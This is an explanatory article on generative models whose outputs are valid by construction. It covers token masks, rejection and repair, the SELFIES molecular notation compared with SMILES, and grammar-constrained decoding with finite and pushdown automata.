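# Generative models whose every output is valid by construction

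## What it means for every sample to be valid

A generative model is a program that produces new objects resembling a collection of examples, such as sentences, molecules or circuit designs. Its designers fit a probability distribution to the examples, and each run of the model draws a sample from that distribution. Many of these objects must obey strict rules. A computer program must parse, an atom can form only so many bonds, and a logic circuit must compute the function that its designer specified. An ordinary generative model learns such rules only as strong tendencies, so some of its samples break them. Other models have the rules built into the sampling procedure and cannot output an object that breaks them, however badly they were trained.

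### Sampling one token at a time

Many of these systems are language models or use the same techniques. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. In a circuit generator, a token might be a logic gate. Given the tokens so far, the neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. Softmax turns logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

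The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop, called autoregressive generation, stops when the program draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps (*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, 2025).

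The exponential function never returns zero, so a softmax model gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, including malformed ones, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out. More training makes malformed strings less likely but doesn't eliminate them. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) considers the simplest case, a model that must never produce the token "bad". Suppose we sample a large dataset from the model, delete every text that contains the token and train the model further on the rest. The token becomes rarer, but its probability never reaches zero. Common shortcuts, such as always taking the most probable token, exclude unlikely choices without checking whether the remaining ones are valid.

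### The valid set and the guarantee

The valid set V contains every object that satisfies a stated condition which a program can check. For example, a program can check whether text parses as Python, but not whether it is a good poem. P(x) is the probability that the generator outputs the object x. The generator is valid by construction if P(x) = 0 for every completed object x outside V, whatever its learned weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

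Validity by construction must hold whatever the model's weights are, so an engineer could replace the trained weights with random numbers and still get only valid objects, though probably useless ones. Passing a million tests in a row does not show that a model has this property.

The definition is also somewhat weak. Kim and colleagues point out that a generator that always emits the same valid string satisfies it trivially, so they also require the distribution to stay close to that of the original model. The definition also covers only completed objects. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Circuit Transformer*, built a generator of logic circuits with this kind of guarantee and tested it on 10,240 random circuits. None of its outputs computed a wrong function, but 1.14% of the runs failed because the circuit was still unfinished at the 200-token limit.

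### Four routes, tried on four brackets

For example, of the 16 strings of length 4 made from `(` and `)`, only `(())` and `()()` are balanced. Let V be the set of these two strings.

A model trained on balanced strings can still produce unbalanced ones. Suppose it has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong bracket wherever only one bracket is right. A string of length 4 has three such places (either bracket works in second position), so about 97% of the samples balance. Real systems can do worse. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested small language models on writing JSON, a text format for structured data, to fit a schema that lists the required fields and their types. Without restrictions on the output, between 78.6% and 92.9% of the results conformed, depending on the model.

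Rejection tests each finished string, throws away the failures and tries again. If p is the chance that a sample is valid, the average number of attempts is 1/p. A sampler that picks each bracket by a fair coin flip succeeds with probability 2/16, so it needs 8 attempts on average. The trained model from the last paragraph needs only 1.03, so rejection adds little computation. Kim and colleagues show that rejection also returns valid objects in exactly the model's own proportions. It samples from the conditional distribution, which is the model's distribution restricted to V and rescaled to sum to one.

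Rejection sampling takes many attempts when valid objects are rare. Li and colleagues use the example of placing eight queens on a chessboard, one in each row, so that no queen attacks another. Only 92 of the 16,777,216 placements are solutions, so a sampler choosing placements at random would need about 182,000 attempts on average to find one. *JANUS* (2026), which describes a generator of synthetic data with built-in constraints, reports that for trained models, too, the number of samples rejection needs rises steeply as the constraints tighten, while the constructive generator needs one.

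Repair keeps the failed string and edits it. Changing as few brackets as possible often leaves a tie, since eight of the 16 strings are equally close to `(())` and `()()`. If every tie goes to `(())`, repairing strings generated by coin flips yields `(())` three times out of four, although the coin gives both strings the same probability. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) encounters the same problem in tables of data, where a checker can find a violation without specifying the fix. The method still uses repair because rejection accepts too few rows when violations are common. It has to make repairs in a fixed order, since recomputing a column to satisfy an equation can break an inequality that an earlier repair had restored.

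The last option is to build the string so that it is always valid. The sampler keeps a count of open brackets. It never writes `)` when the count is zero, and it never writes `(` when too few places would remain to close everything. The first bracket must be `(`, and the second can be either. After `((` the sampler has to close twice, and after `()` it has to open and close once more. Every run gives a balanced string at the first attempt. A coin-flip sampler gives each of the two strings half the time, as rejection does, but in general such rules change the relative probabilities of valid outputs. The small language models that wrote JSON reached 100% schema validity once the testers restricted their tokens this way.

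A rejection loop also releases only balanced strings, but the model inside it still puts probability on malformed ones, and with unlucky weights the loop may run for a very long time. A sampler is "valid by construction" if its own distribution is zero outside V, before any finished object is tested. In practice, engineers combine the two approaches. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) explains that loops of checking and retrying survive even in systems that restrict the tokens, because implementations differ in which parts of a schema they support, and some rules, such as agreement between two fields, cannot be expressed in the schema language.

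### Prefixes, masks and dead ends

The counting rule for brackets is an example of a mask, a rule that sets the probability of disallowed next tokens to zero before sampling. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the mask as a term added to the logits before softmax, equal to 0 for each allowed token and −∞ for every other token. Disallowed tokens then have probability exactly zero, and the probabilities of the allowed tokens keep the same ratios to one another. The network's scores can only affect how probability is divided among the allowed tokens, so the guarantee does not depend on the weights.

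*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) uses viable prefixes to define what a mask should allow. A viable prefix is a partial output that some continuation turns into a valid object. The ideal mask allows a token exactly when adding it keeps the prefix viable, and allows the end token exactly when the text is already valid. For example, if the valid objects are sums of numbers with parentheses, the mask should allow `+` after `1`, because `1+2` is a valid sum, and block `)`, because no parenthesis is open. After `(1`, it should allow `)`.

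It can be hard to tell whether a prefix is viable. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model must write a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The prefix `1+2` is viable even though 2 is even, because the next token may continue the number, as in `1+221`. The prefix `1+2+` is not viable, because the 2 can no longer change.

A mask is sound if it never allows a choice that rules out every valid object, and complete if it never blocks a choice that could still lead to one. An unsound mask can lead the sampler to a dead end, a partial output that has passed every check but has no valid completion. Suppose the bracket sampler's mask ignores the remaining space and only forbids `)` when no bracket is open. The sampler can then write `(((`, which no fourth and final bracket can balance. An incomplete mask is harder to notice because every output can still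 be valid. If the sampler must close every bracket immediately, all its strings balance, but it never produces `(())`.

| Rule for the next bracket | Sound | Complete | Average attempts | Balanced strings within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | no | yes | 8 | both |
| No `)` when nothing is open | no | yes | 2.7 | both |
| The same, and no `(` without room to close it | yes | yes | 1 | both |
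| Close every bracket immediately | yes | no | 1 | `()()` only |

The attempts assume a coin flip between the allowed brackets and a check on each finished string.

Running out of tokens is also a practical problem. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes prefixes that are legal at every step but need more tokens to complete than the length limit leaves. A sampler with an unsound mask can still return only valid objects if it tests every finished string first, as the algorithm of Nagy and colleagues does. That algorithm takes longer when its test on prefixes is unsound, because it must back out of dead ends and try other tokens. A final check cannot make up for an incomplete mask, because it cannot recover objects that the sampler could never write.

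### Where the idea comes from

In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Edsger Dijkstra argued for building correctness into a program rather than establishing it afterwards. In his worked example, two processes share a buffer. A producer puts portions of information in and a consumer takes them out, but the consumer must never try to take a portion from an empty buffer. Dijkstra writes n for the number of portions in the buffer and states the requirement as n ≥ 0. Only removing a portion when n is zero can break this requirement, so the program he derives postpones the removal until n is at least 1. If `(` stands for adding a portion and `)` for removing one, this is the rule that forbids closing a bracket when none is open.

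In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) argued that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, and that writing a program first and proving it afterwards only adds to the programmer's burden. He wanted the programmer to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand", and supplied a calculus for doing so in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975). The designer of a masked generator follows only part of this approach, deriving the guard but leaving the choice among the permitted steps to a neural network with no proven properties.

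The prefix tests also come from backtracking search, which builds a solution piece by piece and retreats when a piece cannot fit. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, illustrates it with a puzzle in which four coloured cubes must be lined up so that no colour repeats along any of four sides. Symmetry cuts the 331,776 arrangements to 18,432, and testing the colours after placing each cube cuts the work to 524 cases. Knuth requires only that a partial solution pass its test whenever some longer version of it passes the next one. This leaves a wide choice of tests, with a trade-off that designers of masks still face. The weakest test passes every partial solution, which makes the search brute force. The strongest passes a partial solution only if a full solution extends it, which is viability. The search then hardly ever follows a wrong branch, but each test may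 take a great deal of computation.

Knuth used something close to a masked sampler to estimate how long a search would take. His method followed a random path down the tree of partial solutions, choosing each next piece with equal probability from those that passed the test, without ever backtracking. A masked generative model samples the same way, but with learned probabilities instead of equal ones.

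### Well formed and correct

Everything so far depends on what V contains, and the requirements for belonging to V can be weak. An object is structurally valid if it is well formed, for example a netlist (a list of components and their connections) that a circuit simulator can read. It is functionally valid if it does what somebody asked of it. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function of four binary inputs and two outputs. One of the circuits they draw is well formed but gets one output bit wrong for one of the 16 input combinations, so it is not functionally valid. A functionally valid circuit for a function with N inputs has to be right on all 2^N combinations.

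The gap between valid structure and correct content is large in everyday use. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), each of 21 language models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. A structural guarantee does not close this gap and can make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that forcing small models to obey a schema turned some of their errors into validly formatted wrong answers, which a parser will not flag for a retry. Validity by construction has the same definition for structural and functional validity, but with functional validity, V changes with every request, and a mask has to account for how each token affects the finished object's behaviour.

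The word "circuit" has three meanings in this research. The first is an electronic circuit, a physical or simulated network of components, or its idealised digital version, a logic circuit built from gates such as AND and NOT. The second is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution and can be used to answer some questions about it exactly. The third comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, where a "circuit" is a subnetwork that researchers identify as carrying out a particular task. All three can occur together, as when a language model generates a logic circuit under the guidance of a probabilistic circuit and a researcher looks for an interpretability circuit inside the language model.

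### What counts as evidence

A certificate is evidence of validity that someone can confirm without trusting the neural network. It can cover the whole generator. For example, Bhat and colleagues used Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that the mask of a system called GreatGramma is both sound and complete. The theorem covers every string the mask permits, under stated assumptions about the vocabulary, the grammar and the treatment of spaces. Languages where spacing carries meaning, such as Python, may not meet these assumptions. Bhat and colleagues also found a bug in the published algorithm that could let text end in the middle of a word of the grammar.

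A certificate may instead accompany a single output. For `(())`, it could be the running count of open brackets, 1, 2, 1, 0. Anyone can recompute the count and check that it never drops below zero and ends at zero. This check doesn't require trusting the sampler, but it doesn't show whether the next string will be valid. The decoding method in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* also keeps evidence for unfinished outputs. At every step, it stores one verified completion of the current prefix that fits the remaining budget, such as `))` for the prefix `((`.

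A product setting that enforces a schema does not guarantee that every output is valid. *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed the schema to the model providers for enforcement on 115 tasks. The JSON pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

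## Encodings in which every string decodes to a valid object

Another way to get only valid objects is to let the network output any string and put the rules into the program that turns the string into an object. Such a program is a total decoder if it returns a valid object for every string of symbols. A simple total decoder for strings of four brackets reads from left to right and flips any bracket that breaks the rules. A `)` when nothing is open becomes `(`, and a `(` that leaves too few positions to close every open bracket becomes `)`. All 16 strings then give a balanced result. For example, `))))` decodes to `()()` and `((((` decodes to `(())`.

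This resembles repairing failed strings, but the network is trained on strings that need no correction, because the designers first translate their examples into the decoder's notation. The corrections matter only when the network makes an error.

The best-known total decoder is for molecules. Chemists usually write a molecule as a string in SMILES, a notation Weininger introduced in 1988. Letters stand for atoms, `=` for a double bond and `#` for a triple bond, while single bonds and most hydrogen atoms are omitted. Parentheses enclose side branches, and matching digits mark two atoms that bond to close a ring. For instance, acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`.

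In *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES) library*, Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023) describe two ways a network can get SMILES wrong. The string `C(CC` never closes its parenthesis, so it describes no molecule. The string `CO=C` parses, but it gives the oxygen atom three bonds, counting the double bond as two, when oxygen normally forms two. The number of bonds an atom forms, counted this way, is its valence. In *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)*, Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2019) proposed a notation that rules out both errors.

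### Counting the bonds that remain

A SELFIES string is a row of symbols in square brackets, such as `[C]` for a carbon atom or `[=O]` for an oxygen atom attached by a double bond. The decoder builds the molecule from left to right and tracks how many more bonds the latest atom can form. Suppose that number is *i*, the next atom can form ℓ bonds in total, and its symbol specifies a bond of order *d* (1 for single, 2 for double, 3 for triple). The decoder then makes a bond of order min(*i*, ℓ, *d*), which lowers the specified order if it is too high for either atom.

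Lo and colleagues work through the string `[=C][O][#C][F][C]`, with four bonds for carbon, two for oxygen and one for fluorine.

| Symbol | What the decoder does | SMILES so far | Bonds left on the latest atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[=C]` | Places a carbon and ignores `=`, since there is no earlier atom | `C` | 4 |
| `[O]` | Adds an oxygen by a single bond | `CO` | 1 |
| `[#C]` | Reduces the triple bond to a single one | `COC` | 3 |
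| `[F]` | Adds a fluorine by a single bond | `COCF` | 0 |
| `[C]` | Ignores the symbol | `COCF` | 0 |

Copying the same atoms and bonds directly into SMILES would give `CO#CFC`, which is invalid because the oxygen would have four bonds and the fluorine two.

Side branches need another device, because a parenthesis can always go unmatched. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) explains that SELFIES has no closing symbol and instead gives the branch's length in the symbol after the start of the branch. Every symbol doubles as a number, with `[C]` standing for 0, `[Ring1]` for 1 and so on, and the decoder adds one to get the length. In `[O][C][=Branch1][C][=O][=C]`, the decoder reads the second `[C]` as 0 rather than as an atom, so the branch contains one symbol, `[=O]`. The main chain then has only one free bond left for the final `[=C]`, so its double bond becomes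 single and the result is `OC(=O)C`, acetic acid again. If a string ends before its branch does, the decoder uses whatever symbols there are.

Rings are harder because they add a bond to an earlier atom, which may have used up its valence by then. The decoder therefore keeps a list of the ring bonds that the string specifies, builds the rest of the molecule, and then goes through the list in order. It adds a ring bond only if both atoms still have free valence, lowering the bond order if necessary, and otherwise leaves the ring open.

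*Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* (Thurnhofer-Hemsi, García-Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea but tracks the remaining bonds quite differently. It starts from a hydrogen molecule and keeps a pointer to one of its atoms. The instruction `C` replaces that hydrogen with a carbon carrying three new hydrogens. The hydrogens serve as the count of remaining bonds, so no atom can have too many. If there are too few hydrogens for a triple bond, the instruction for one makes a double bond instead, or a single bond if there are too few for a double.

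### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for every string of SELFIES symbols, whatever produced it. Lo and colleagues give a short program that picks ten symbols at random and decodes them into a valid molecule without using a neural network.

"Legal" here means that the string describes a molecule in which no atom exceeds the bond limit set in a table. By default, the table allows neutral carbon four bonds, nitrogen three, phosphorus five and sulfur six. Elements outside the table get a limit of eight, which Lo and colleagues say may be too loose for silicon or selenium. The table is also too strict in places. No SELFIES string can produce perchloric acid under the default settings, because its chlorine atom forms seven bonds and the default limit is one. In the terms used for masks, the default rules are incomplete for the set of real molecules. Users can change the table, but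 a limit of 1,000 bonds per atom, for example, would guarantee only that the string parses.

Krenn and colleagues described SELFIES as able to represent every molecule. To support this, they encoded and decoded all 72 million molecules in the public database PubChem whose SMILES strings are shorter than 500 characters. This required an extended set of symbols, including some without bond limits. The range of molecules SELFIES can represent therefore depends on its table of bond limits as well as on its notation.

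Counting bonds doesn't show whether a molecule is stable, whether a chemist could make it, or whether it would be useful. Ten `[O]` symbols in a row decode to a chain of ten oxygen atoms. Each atom has the correct two bonds, but the chain would fall apart.

### Many strings for one molecule, and large effects from small edits

A total decoder maps strings that would otherwise be errors to objects that other strings already describe. In the bracket decoder, only the second bracket affects the result, so eight strings decode to `(())` and eight to `()()`. In the SELFIES example, the first and third symbols could each have been `[C]`, `[=C]` or `[#C]` without changing the molecule. The decoder also ignores anything after the `[F]`.

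SMILES has duplicates too, since `COCF` and `FCOC` describe the same molecule from opposite ends. But SELFIES also has strings in which part of the text has no effect, and this changes what an untrained generator produces. If a program picks only from `[C]`, `[O]` and `[F]`, with equal probability, each symbol after the first has a one in three chance of being the fluorine that ends the chain. The molecules therefore have about four atoms on average (not counting hydrogen), even if the strings are hundreds of symbols long. Training removes most of this effect, but the probability of a molecule is still the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that decode to it.

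Single edits can also have large effects. Ten `[C]` symbols decode to decane, a chain of ten carbons. Replacing the second with `[F]` leaves `CF`, a molecule with one carbon and one fluorine, and drops the other eight carbons. Deleting `[=Branch1]` from the string for acetic acid turns the length symbol into a carbon atom and produces a different compound, `OCC=O`. *De Novo Generation of Hit-like Molecules from Gene Expression Profiles* (2024) gives this sensitivity as one reason for generating SMILES instead. Thurnhofer-Hemsi and colleagues criticize both SELFIES and SMILES because similar strings often describe very different molecules. They designed their instructions so that a small change in the string usually makes a small change in the molecule.

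SELFIES strings are also longer than SMILES strings and vary more in length, as *MolReps* (Deng and Morris, 2026) found by counting tokens for the same molecules in several notations.

### Where it helps most: mutation and search

The strongest evidence for SELFIES comes from methods that change strings at random, such as genetic algorithms, which mutate good candidates and keep the best results. Krenn and colleagues started from the string for the drug MDMA and replaced symbols at random. After one, two and three changes, 9.9%, 3.0% and 1.1% of the SMILES strings were still valid. For DeepSMILES, an earlier notation that removes many of the syntax errors, the figures were 35.1%, 18.4% and 9.8%. All of the SELFIES strings remained valid. By the 1/*p* rule for rejection, a search with SMILES would need about 10 attempts for each valid single mutation and about 90 for each valid triple mutation.

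Krenn and colleagues found a similar advantage in a variational autoencoder. One network in this kind of model compresses each molecule to a point in a continuous space, and another turns points back into strings. Chemists use it to search for better molecules by moving through the space. When the model was trained on SMILES, only a small fraction of the space decoded to valid molecules. With SELFIES all of it did, and sampling found more than 100 times as many different valid molecules.

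They also trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, trained to detect them, classifies as real. They tried 200 settings for each notation and drew 10,000 samples from each model. The best SELFIES model produced 7,889 different valid molecules, more than four times as many as the best SMILES model, which produced 1,855. However, these counts include any valid molecule, even one that looks nothing like the training data.

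### Skinnider's objection

Skinnider's 2024 paper *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* challenged SELFIES on how closely its outputs resemble the training data. It found that language models generating SMILES learned the training distribution better than those generating SELFIES, even though some of the SMILES strings were invalid. The proposed explanation, described in the reading notes *Core Contribution*, is that invalid strings tend to be ones to which the model gave a low probability, so discarding them also removes many of its worst samples.

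The decane example shows how this could happen. If a model mistakenly writes a fluorine in the middle of a carbon chain, the SMILES string is `CFCCCCCCCC`, which a checker rejects because the fluorine has two bonds. In SELFIES, the same error gives a valid molecule with one carbon, which stays in the results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 samples contain an error and the SMILES checker catches 80 of them. Of the 920 molecules left, 20 are poor, or about 2%. The SELFIES decoder returns all 1,000, and 10% of them are poor.

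*ChemFixer* (Park, Song and Lee, 2025) reports that Skinnider also found that SELFIES biased the kinds of molecules models generated and weakened the models' ability to generalize. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* (2024), Skinnider concluded that enforcing validity hampers learning and limits how much of chemistry a model explores.

The objection is a good one for anyone who wants samples that resemble a collection of known molecules. Sampling and checking strings takes little compute, so losing a tenth of them hardly matters. The objection has less force against using SELFIES in a genetic algorithm, where the strings come from random edits and nine in ten would be lost with SMILES. A SELFIES user could also discard the samples with the lowest probability, since the network already computes the probabilities, but this would require choosing a cutoff. The rules of SMILES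 provide a rough filter without one.

### Large language models and SmiSelf

Later work used large language models, which were trained on far more SMILES than SELFIES. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 ten worked examples and asked it to write molecules that matched English descriptions. With SMILES, 89.9% of its answers were valid and 28.0% were exactly the right molecule. With SELFIES, all its answers were valid after the researchers deleted any symbols outside the SELFIES alphabet, but only 17.9% were exactly right.

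Familiarity probably explains part of this difference. Tao and colleagues point out that SMILES is much older and far more common in the scientific literature. But they also cite a 2021 study by Skinnider and colleagues in which models needed many more training examples in SELFIES than in SMILES to reach the same quality. *MolReasoner* (2025) provides evidence in favor of SELFIES. It compares two identical models trained further to describe molecules in English, one reading SMILES and the other SELFIES. The SELFIES model scored more than 4.5 times as high on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference text. This task doesn't test output validity, since the molecule is the input, but the result suggests that a language model can learn to read SELFIES well.

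Tao and colleagues propose letting the model write SMILES and using SELFIES only to fix invalid strings. Their method, SmiSelf, first reads the invalid string with a tolerant parser and builds a graph of the atoms. One of their examples, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`, has an extra parenthesis at the end and a carbon with five bonds. The parser skips the parenthesis. SmiSelf then converts the graph to SELFIES and back, and the decoder reduces one of that carbon's double bonds to a single bond, which produces aspirin.

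SmiSelf raised the validity of GPT-4's answers from 89.9% to 100%, but the share of exactly right answers rose only from 28.0% to 28.2%. About 10% of the answers needed repair, and only about one in fifty of those was the right molecule after repair, compared with nearly one in three of the answers that were valid from the start. Skinnider's account predicts this difference, although the repair may also have spoiled some answers that were nearly right.

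Another of their tests came out differently. They showed GPT-3.5 examples of acrylates, a class of molecules used to make plastics, and asked it for 100 new ones. Only 23 of the strings were valid, and 19 of those were acrylates. After repair, all 100 were valid and 83 were acrylates. The 77 broken strings had yielded 64 acrylates, or about 83%, the same rate as among the strings that were valid from the start. Most of the broken strings seem to have described the right kind of molecule with slips in punctuation, and discarding them would have lost most of the acrylates. However, it is easier to produce some member of a class than one particular molecule, so a clumsy repair can still pass this test.

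Park and colleagues also treat invalid strings as molecules worth recovering. They trained a second network, ChemFixer, on pairs of broken and correct SMILES strings. It improved the validity of several generators' output, but because it is also a network that writes SMILES, it lacks SELFIES' guarantee of validity.

### One model trained on both notations

In *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) largely removed the problem of familiarity by training language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on molecules in both notations, along with proteins and scientific text. They then compared SMILES and SELFIES versions of each model on the same tasks.

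When the models generated molecules freely, 99.5% to 99.9% of the SELFIES outputs were valid, compared with 95.1% to 99.4% of the SMILES outputs. The gap is far smaller than in the mutation tests because a well-trained model rarely makes the errors that SELFIES prevents.

The SELFIES versions do not reach 100% because the decoder's guarantee covers only strings of SELFIES symbols. BioMatrix's vocabulary also contains ordinary English, so it sometimes produces a fragment of text or a malformed bracket. Pei and colleagues also attribute some failures to outputs that hit the length limit. Under the rules of Lo and colleagues, a string cut off between two symbols would still decode, so these failures presumably come from cuts inside a symbol or from how BioMatrix handles unfinished output. The system as a whole is therefore not valid by construction, but masking every token except the SELFIES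 symbols and the end marker would prevent most of the invalid outputs.

SMILES was far better when Pei and colleagues' instructions specified a molecule's number of atoms, number of bonds, or functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms such as a benzene ring.

| Task (4-billion-parameter model) | SMILES | SELFIES |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation, valid (MOSES test) | 0.983 | 0.998 |
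| Specified atom counts, success | 0.2774 | 0.0262 |
| Specified bond counts, success | 0.1104 | 0.0056 |
| Specified functional groups, success | 0.2714 | 0.0048 |
| Predicting a reaction's product, exact match | 0.779 | 0.691 |
| Lowering predicted heart toxicity, success | 0.71 | 0.94 |

They attribute the failures to the fact that a symbol's meaning depends on what precedes it, which is also what makes the decoder total. The string `[C][C][Branch1][C][C][C][C]` contains six `[C]` symbols but only five carbon atoms, because one of the symbols gives the length of the branch. Similarly, benzene is `[C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1]`, which has four equals signs but three double bonds, because `[=Branch1]` is read as a number. In SMILES, a model can count atoms and double bonds more or less by counting characters.

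The explanation is less convincing for functional groups. Pei and colleagues note that SELFIES splits one of the two rings in biphenyl into separate pieces, but their SMILES string for biphenyl, which begins `c1ccc(cc1)`, also interrupts that ring with a parenthesis. The larger SELFIES model also did worse than the smaller one, at 0.0048 against 0.0098. When asked to add a specified component to an existing molecule, the SELFIES version succeeded 91% of the time, close to the 93% for SMILES. The notation may well make these requests harder, but some of the collapse probably has another cause, perhaps how the models were tuned for this task.

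The 4-billion-parameter SELFIES model usually did better than the SMILES model when the instruction was to improve a property of a molecule and the means were left open. One task was to reduce a molecule's predicted tendency to block hERG, a channel in heart cells that many drugs disturb. The SELFIES model succeeded 94% of the time and the SMILES model 71%. Their outputs were valid 99% and 85% of the time, respectively, so invalid strings account for at most 14 points of the 23-point difference. Among valid outputs, the SELFIES model succeeded about 95% of the time and the SMILES model about 84%.

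## Blocking invalid tokens with a grammar

A total decoder like the one for SELFIES works only when its designers can choose the notation. A web service requires ordinary JSON and a database requires ordinary SQL, so a model that writes for them has to follow an existing format. The usual solution is grammar-constrained decoding, which restricts the next token using a formal description of the format and leaves the network unchanged. At each step, a program called an engine works out which tokens would keep the text so far a viable prefix and masks the others. The sampler draws one of the remaining tokens, and the engine updates its record of the text's position in the format.

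*Eliminating hallucinations (fast!) in Large Language Models with Finite State Machines* (Louf, Klett and Simpson, 2023) gives a small example. The output must be a decimal number, and the vocabulary has four tokens: `a`, `.`, `.2` and `1`. Only `1` can start the number, so its probability becomes 1. After `1`, the tokens `.`, `.2` and `1` are all possible, and if the network scores every token equally, each has a probability of 1/3. If the network draws `.`, the next token must be `1` again.

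### Patterns and finite automata

Louf and colleagues describe the decimal number with a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. Their expression, `[0-9]+\.[0-9]+`, matches one or more digits, a dot, and one or more digits. A program can turn a regular expression into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and rules for which state each character leads to. A text matches the pattern if it leaves the automaton in an accepting state.

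The simplest way to compute the mask is to try every token at every step. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that means 50,000 tests for each token of output, which takes far longer than running the network. But the mask depends only on the automaton's current state, so a program can compute it for every state before generation starts. The table for the decimal number fits on a few lines. Each entry gives the state the token leads to, and a dash means the mask blocks the token.

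| Current state | `a` | `.` | `.2` | `1` | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | – | – | – | whole number | – |
| Whole number | – | after the dot | decimals | whole number | – |
| After the dot | – | – | – | decimals | – |
| Decimals | – | – | – | decimals | stop |

During generation, the mask is then just a row of this table.

A finite automaton can check brackets nested up to ten deep by using a separate state for each depth, but no finite number of states is enough for every depth. JSON objects and programming language expressions can nest to any depth.

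### Grammars and the stack

A context-free grammar handles nesting with rules that can refer to themselves. In Bhat and colleagues' grammar for the parenthesized sums mentioned earlier, a sum is a term, or a term followed by `+` and another sum. A term is a number, or a sum in parentheses. The grammar's basic symbols, called terminals, are number, `+`, `(` and `)`.

The matching machine is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. A stack is a pile of notes from which the machine can read and remove only the top one. The automaton for sums adds a note when it reads `(` and removes one when it reads `)`. If there is no note to remove, it rejects the `)`. The pile can grow without limit, so the automaton can handle any depth of nesting. However, a stack isn't enough to check that a program declares every variable before using it, because the note recording the declaration may be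 under later notes.

The way a grammar is written also affects how quickly masks can be computed. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that two grammars for the same set of strings always give the same masks but can need very different amounts of work. For example, consider two grammars that accept any string of the letters *a* and *b*. One defines a string as a letter followed by a shorter string, and needs constant work per letter. The other builds longer strings by joining any two shorter ones. A long string can then be divided in many ways, and if the parser records them all, its work per letter grows with the square of the length so far.

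### Why the mask is hard to compute

The table for decimal numbers has one row per state, but a pushdown automaton's stack can have infinitely many contents, so an engine can't list a mask for each.

A second problem is that the model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's terminals. Programs that read formal languages usually work in two stages. A lexer groups characters into terminals, turning `12+3` into number, `+`, number, and a parser then checks the order of the terminals. Bhat and colleagues give the examples of the tokens `tru`, which is only part of the terminal `true`, and `}]`, which is two terminals. *LLGuidance*, Moskal, Nori and colleagues' description of their widely used masking engine, shows how the Llama 3 tokenizer splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them is `","`, which closes one string, adds a comma and opens the next string. An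 engine therefore has to work out what each token would do to a terminal that may be half finished, as well as which terminals may come next.

It also has to compute each mask quickly. Moskal and colleagues put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the model and on how many requests the server handles at once. The CPU can compute the mask while the GPU runs the network, so a mask that is ready in time causes almost no delay. But Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a limit of one millisecond leaves about 8 nanoseconds per token.

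An engine can save time by arranging the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. In Moskal and colleagues' example, the output must consist of digits and the vocabulary has 12 tokens, including `a`, `ab`, `and`, `1`, `10`, `1e` and `1e2`. Once `a` fails, the engine can skip every other token that starts with `a`, and once `1e` fails, it can skip `1e2`. It needs six tests instead of 12.

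### GreatGramma's tables

Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, solve the alignment problem mostly in advance. Their system, GreatGramma, first builds a finite automaton for the lexer, whose state records which terminal the text is in the middle of. It then builds a "token spanner table", which lists the sequences of terminals that a token could produce for each lexer state and token, including the terminal it leaves unfinished.

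In the grammar of sums, if the text so far is `1`, the lexer is in the middle of a number, because another digit might follow. The token `2` would only extend the number, so its entry is "number". The token `+` would finish the number and start a new terminal, so its entry is "number, `+`". The longer token `)+` has the entry "number, `)`, `+`".

Before generation, GreatGramma also reverses the table so that it can look up all the tokens that produce a given sequence. Many tokens share a sequence, so there are far fewer sequences to test than tokens. For each combination of lexer state and parser state, GreatGramma then sorts the sequences by whether the result depends on what the parser's stack contains. If the parser accepts a sequence with an empty stack, it will accept it with any stack. It will never accept a sequence that it rejects even when GreatGramma ignores the stack. GreatGramma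 only needs to test the remaining sequences during generation.

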